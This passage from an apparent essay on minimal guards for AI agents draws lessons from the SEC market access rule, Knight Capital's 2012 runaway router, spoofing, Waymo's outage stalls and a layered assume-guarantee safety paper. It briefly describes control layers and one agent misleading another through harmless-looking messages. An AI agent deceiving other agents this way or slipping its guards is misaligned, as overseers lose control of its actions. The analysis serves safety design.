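Brokers had been letting customers such as hedge funds send orders to exchanges under the broker's name, sometimes without any checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which adopted the rule, cites an estimate that this unchecked, or "naked", access accounted for 38 percent of US daily trading volume. It also gives the example of a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the program would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

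The rule requires a broker's system to check every order before it reaches the exchange. The system must reject an order that would exceed the customer's preset credit limit or the broker's limit on its own capital. It must also reject likely mistakes, such as duplicates or orders with an implausible price or size. In the SEC's example, someone who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 instead enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000.

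This is an enforcement point with caps. The broker has to control it directly, because a customer that controlled its own limits would, in the SEC's words, "be policing itself". The system also has to count orders when they are sent, without waiting to see which go through, much as a spending guard reserves money before each call.

A broker may divide a customer's limit among several exchanges. If the total is $1 million and there are five exchanges, each gets $200,000, and the broker may not raise one exchange's limit just because another's is unused. Khan's sub-agents could divide their budget in the same way, but whatever one sub-agent left unused would likewise be unavailable to the others.

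### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares, was already subject to the rule when one of its systems malfunctioned on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the malfunction, and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The system was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained code for a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still stopped once an order was filled.

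In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg, but a technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, that server ran Power Peg, which kept trading long after it had filled the customers' orders. In 45 minutes, Power Peg made more than 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders. Knight was left owning $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in others, and it lost more than $460 million closing these positions.

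Knight had several guards, but none stopped the orders. The account where the unwanted trades collected had a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. Managers noticed the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limit or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. A separate price check didn't apply to orders received before the market opened, which included all 212. Another system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before trading began, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

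Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. While the router kept trading, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made things worse, because those servers then began to run Power Peg too.

By a rough calculation, a working $2 million limit on the account could have cut Knight's loss from $460 million to around $140,000. Knight's final positions came to $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million for each second of the 45 minutes, so at a steady pace the account would have passed the limit in about a second. The estimate also assumes that losses were proportional to the positions. A hard limit might also have stopped ordinary trading on other days, since the account held several kinds of positions.

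The SEC found that Knight should have linked its capital limits to an automatic block on new orders, and that it had no check comparing orders leaving the router with those entering it. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### Spoofing within the limits

Credit limits are much less useful against a trader who sends a modest number of dishonest orders. Suppose a trader wants to sell 1,000 shares of a stock priced at $10. She first enters orders to buy 20,000 shares at $9.95, intending to cancel them. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and offer to pay more. She sells her 1,000 shares at $10.10 and cancels the buy orders, making an extra $100. This is called spoofing. The false orders total $199,000, so they all pass a broker's check with a $1 million credit limit.

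A complaint that the SEC (2026) filed in August defines spoofing by the trader's intent to move the price with orders that aren't genuine. An honest buyer who changes her mind could send the same orders and cancellations, so the broker's check can't distinguish her from a spoofer in a single round, just as Ana's guard can't distinguish a supplier from an impostor.

Repetition gives investigators more evidence. The SEC (2015) charged a New York firm, Briargate Trading, with placing sham orders on one side of the market and real ones on the other. A day trader who settled with the SEC (2021) had made more than $1.8 million from a similar scheme. At $100 a round, a trader would need 18,000 rounds to make that much, which would leave a long record. But investigators examine that record only after other traders have lost money.

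The market access rule allows for this delay. A broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately, but they may look for manipulation later. The SEC adopted automatic limits for runaway orders and left fraud to slower methods. An agent's owner can divide the work the same way if she can tolerate discovering the harm late. Disclosure of a customer's medical details, for example, can't be undone the way a stock exchange can cancel some mistaken trades.

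### False confidence

Perhaps the most serious objection to minimal guards is that people will trust them too much. Knight is the best evidence for this. Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the firm complied. They didn't ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or notice that the monitoring screen could not stop an order. The chief executive later certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule.

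In an earlier accident, in October 2011, a Knight trading desk used leftover test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a line to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send bad orders for other reasons.

The illustrative year shows how little overconfidence it takes to cancel the benefit. With guards that cost $1,000, the company is $1,950 ahead as long as the chance of a disclosure stays at 0.5 percent. Suppose its staff now relax and give the agent access to more customer records. If this raises the chance to q, the company's expected cost is

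$1,050 + $1,000 + $2,000,000 × q.

This equals the original $14,000 when q is about 0.6 percent, or one chance in 167. If q rose from one in 200 to more than that, the company would be worse off than it was without guards, and nobody would notice such a small change from experience.

The company can use the guards without becoming complacent. Knight's reviews started from a list of controls. If reviewers started instead from what the agent can do, and listed what would stop each harm, they would find nothing to list beside "harmful disclosure". The company should also test each guard by deliberately exceeding its limit in a safe environment. Such a test would have shown at once that Knight's $2 million limit did not work. Knight's case shows that a firm can mistake a number in its records for a guard. It does not show that working guards make people careless, because Knight's most important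 limit was not working.

### Interruptions and rising limits

Guards can also interrupt useful work. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes how Waymo's driverless taxis blocked junctions during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many requests came at once that answers were late, and the taxis blocked junctions while they waited. Waymo, which has an interest in playing down the failure, said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day.

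Traders raised a similar concern about the market access rule. Under some strategies, only a small share of the orders they send go through, so counting every order in full would greatly overstate the risk. The SEC let brokers discount open orders by their likelihood of going through. Suppose a customer has a limit of $1 million and 30 open orders of $100,000 each, and the broker's model estimates that 10 percent will go through. The full count is $3 million, but the discounted count is $300,000, so the customer can keep trading. But if a sudden price change causes all 30 to go through, the customer's exposure is three times the limit. With the discount, the limit no longer guarantees a maximum exposure, and the SEC told brokers to keep checking their models' accuracy.

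For agents, some of the evidence points the other way, because people can let an agent work unsupervised inside a tight boundary. Anthropic and Cursor both reported fewer interruptions with sandboxes, though both companies sell the agents in question. The token budgets in *Bounded Autonomy* also did little to hinder ordinary work, but badly chosen budgets could have stopped many tasks.

People who find a guard annoying may loosen it. After the power cut, Waymo said it was giving its cars information about outages so that they could drive "more decisively", and Brooks expects it to remove the confirmation check. With a spending cap, the danger is that each refusal leads someone to raise it a little, until it never refuses anything. The arithmetic makes the first increases look harmless. In the illustrative year, a cap of B dollars reduces the expected loss from a loop by

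10% × ($20,000 − B).

The saving is $1,950 with the original cap of $500, and $1,500 if the company raises the cap to $5,000. At $20,000 it is zero, although the cap still appears in the list of controls. The automatic increase in Agentic Labs' Google spending ceiling is an extreme example, but one case doesn't show how often companies raise their agents' limits this way.

Part of the answer is in the SEC's market access rule. The SEC expects a broker to record why it chose each customer's credit limit and to keep checking that the limit is still appropriate. Only the broker's own staff may change it. A company could require a written reason for every increase in an agent's cap, from someone other than the person whose work the cap interrupted. It could also make increases expire after a day or a week. These requirements add some work, but a cap that needs raising every week was probably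 set too low.

### Effort spent elsewhere

The remaining objection is that minimal guards draw attention from harder problems. In the illustrative year, a measure that cut the chance of a disclosure by 30 percent would save $3,000, slightly more than the cap and scope limits together. If the projects cost the same and the company had time for only one, it should choose that measure. But it rarely has to choose, since a spending cap can take an afternoon, and both projects are worthwhile if each costs less than it saves. Knight's experience suggests that the paperwork takes more attention than the guards. A year after the rule took effect, Knight's staff were still adding missing systems to the description of its controls, and reviewers had to correct that document before they could evaluate anything.

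Brooks, whose layered robot of 1986 had one of the early collision guards, expects much of the harder work to happen outside the model. He predicts that from 2026 through 2035 language models will have "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in" around them, and says that for most applications nobody has invented these mechanisms yet. His main concern is models that make things up, so his prediction covers far more than caps on API calls. As early evidence, he points to the rapid improvement of specialised coding assistants. He also mentions bus advertisements from a company that offers to "guardrail your AI", which show that the company expects customers but not that its product works.

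A familiar guard may need a new mechanism on a different kind of robot. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors. On the robots that Brooks's company Rethink Robotics sold, cutting the power could have dropped a heavy arm on someone beneath it, so the company designed a circuit that used the unpowered motors as brakes. A walking robot that loses power may fall on someone, and Brooks says engineers still have to invent a solution.

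In a May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue that no single guard can be enough, however good it is. Their example is a robot that a caregiver sends to check on residents in three rooms. Before it sets off, one layer checks whether the plan matches the caregiver's request and the home's rules. A second layer uses sensor data to check whether conditions allow the plan, and blocks the visit to Room 15 because a clinical procedure is under way there. While the robot moves, a third layer limits its speed and force. The information for each check becomes available at a different time, so a guard that works only at one stage must miss something.

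Each layer has a contract. If its assumptions hold, it keeps its promise with some probability. With probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the three layers, the chance that the whole system is safe is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2,

or zero if that is negative. Three layers that are each 99 percent reliable give at least 97 percent. If the layer that checks the plan is only 60 percent reliable, perfecting the other two raises the guarantee only to 60 percent. In the same way, a flawless spending cap can't make up for a weak check on what an agent's emails say.

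The claim that three layers are necessary does not rule out a single program that makes all three checks at the right times, because Bensalem and colleagues would say that such a program contains three layers. They did not test the architecture on a working system. They also acknowledge that it does not guarantee that the agent gets its work done, since a layer could meet its contract by blocking everything.

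They list three problems that researchers must solve before companies can rely on such a system, including how to estimate the probabilities. Standard statistical methods assume independent observations, but each step of an agent's run depends on the steps before it. The estimates also become out of date whenever the company changes the model. Layers that use the same language model may also fail together.

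Another problem arises when conditions drift from those the designers assumed. An ordinary contract gives no guarantee once its assumption is even slightly false. Bensalem and colleagues want guarantees that weaken in proportion to the violation. This is straightforward for a speed limit, since a robot can be 1 percent or 50 percent over it. Doing the same for an agent's plan requires a way to measure how far apart two meanings are, which nobody has for the kinds of text that language models handle.

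The third problem arises when agents work together. One agent can mislead another with messages that each look harmless, and checking the plan against the user's request doesn't show whether those messages are true or who is behind them. Bensalem and colleagues propose adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a person with the authority to give it. They consider this the most urgent extension once the single-agent problems are solved.
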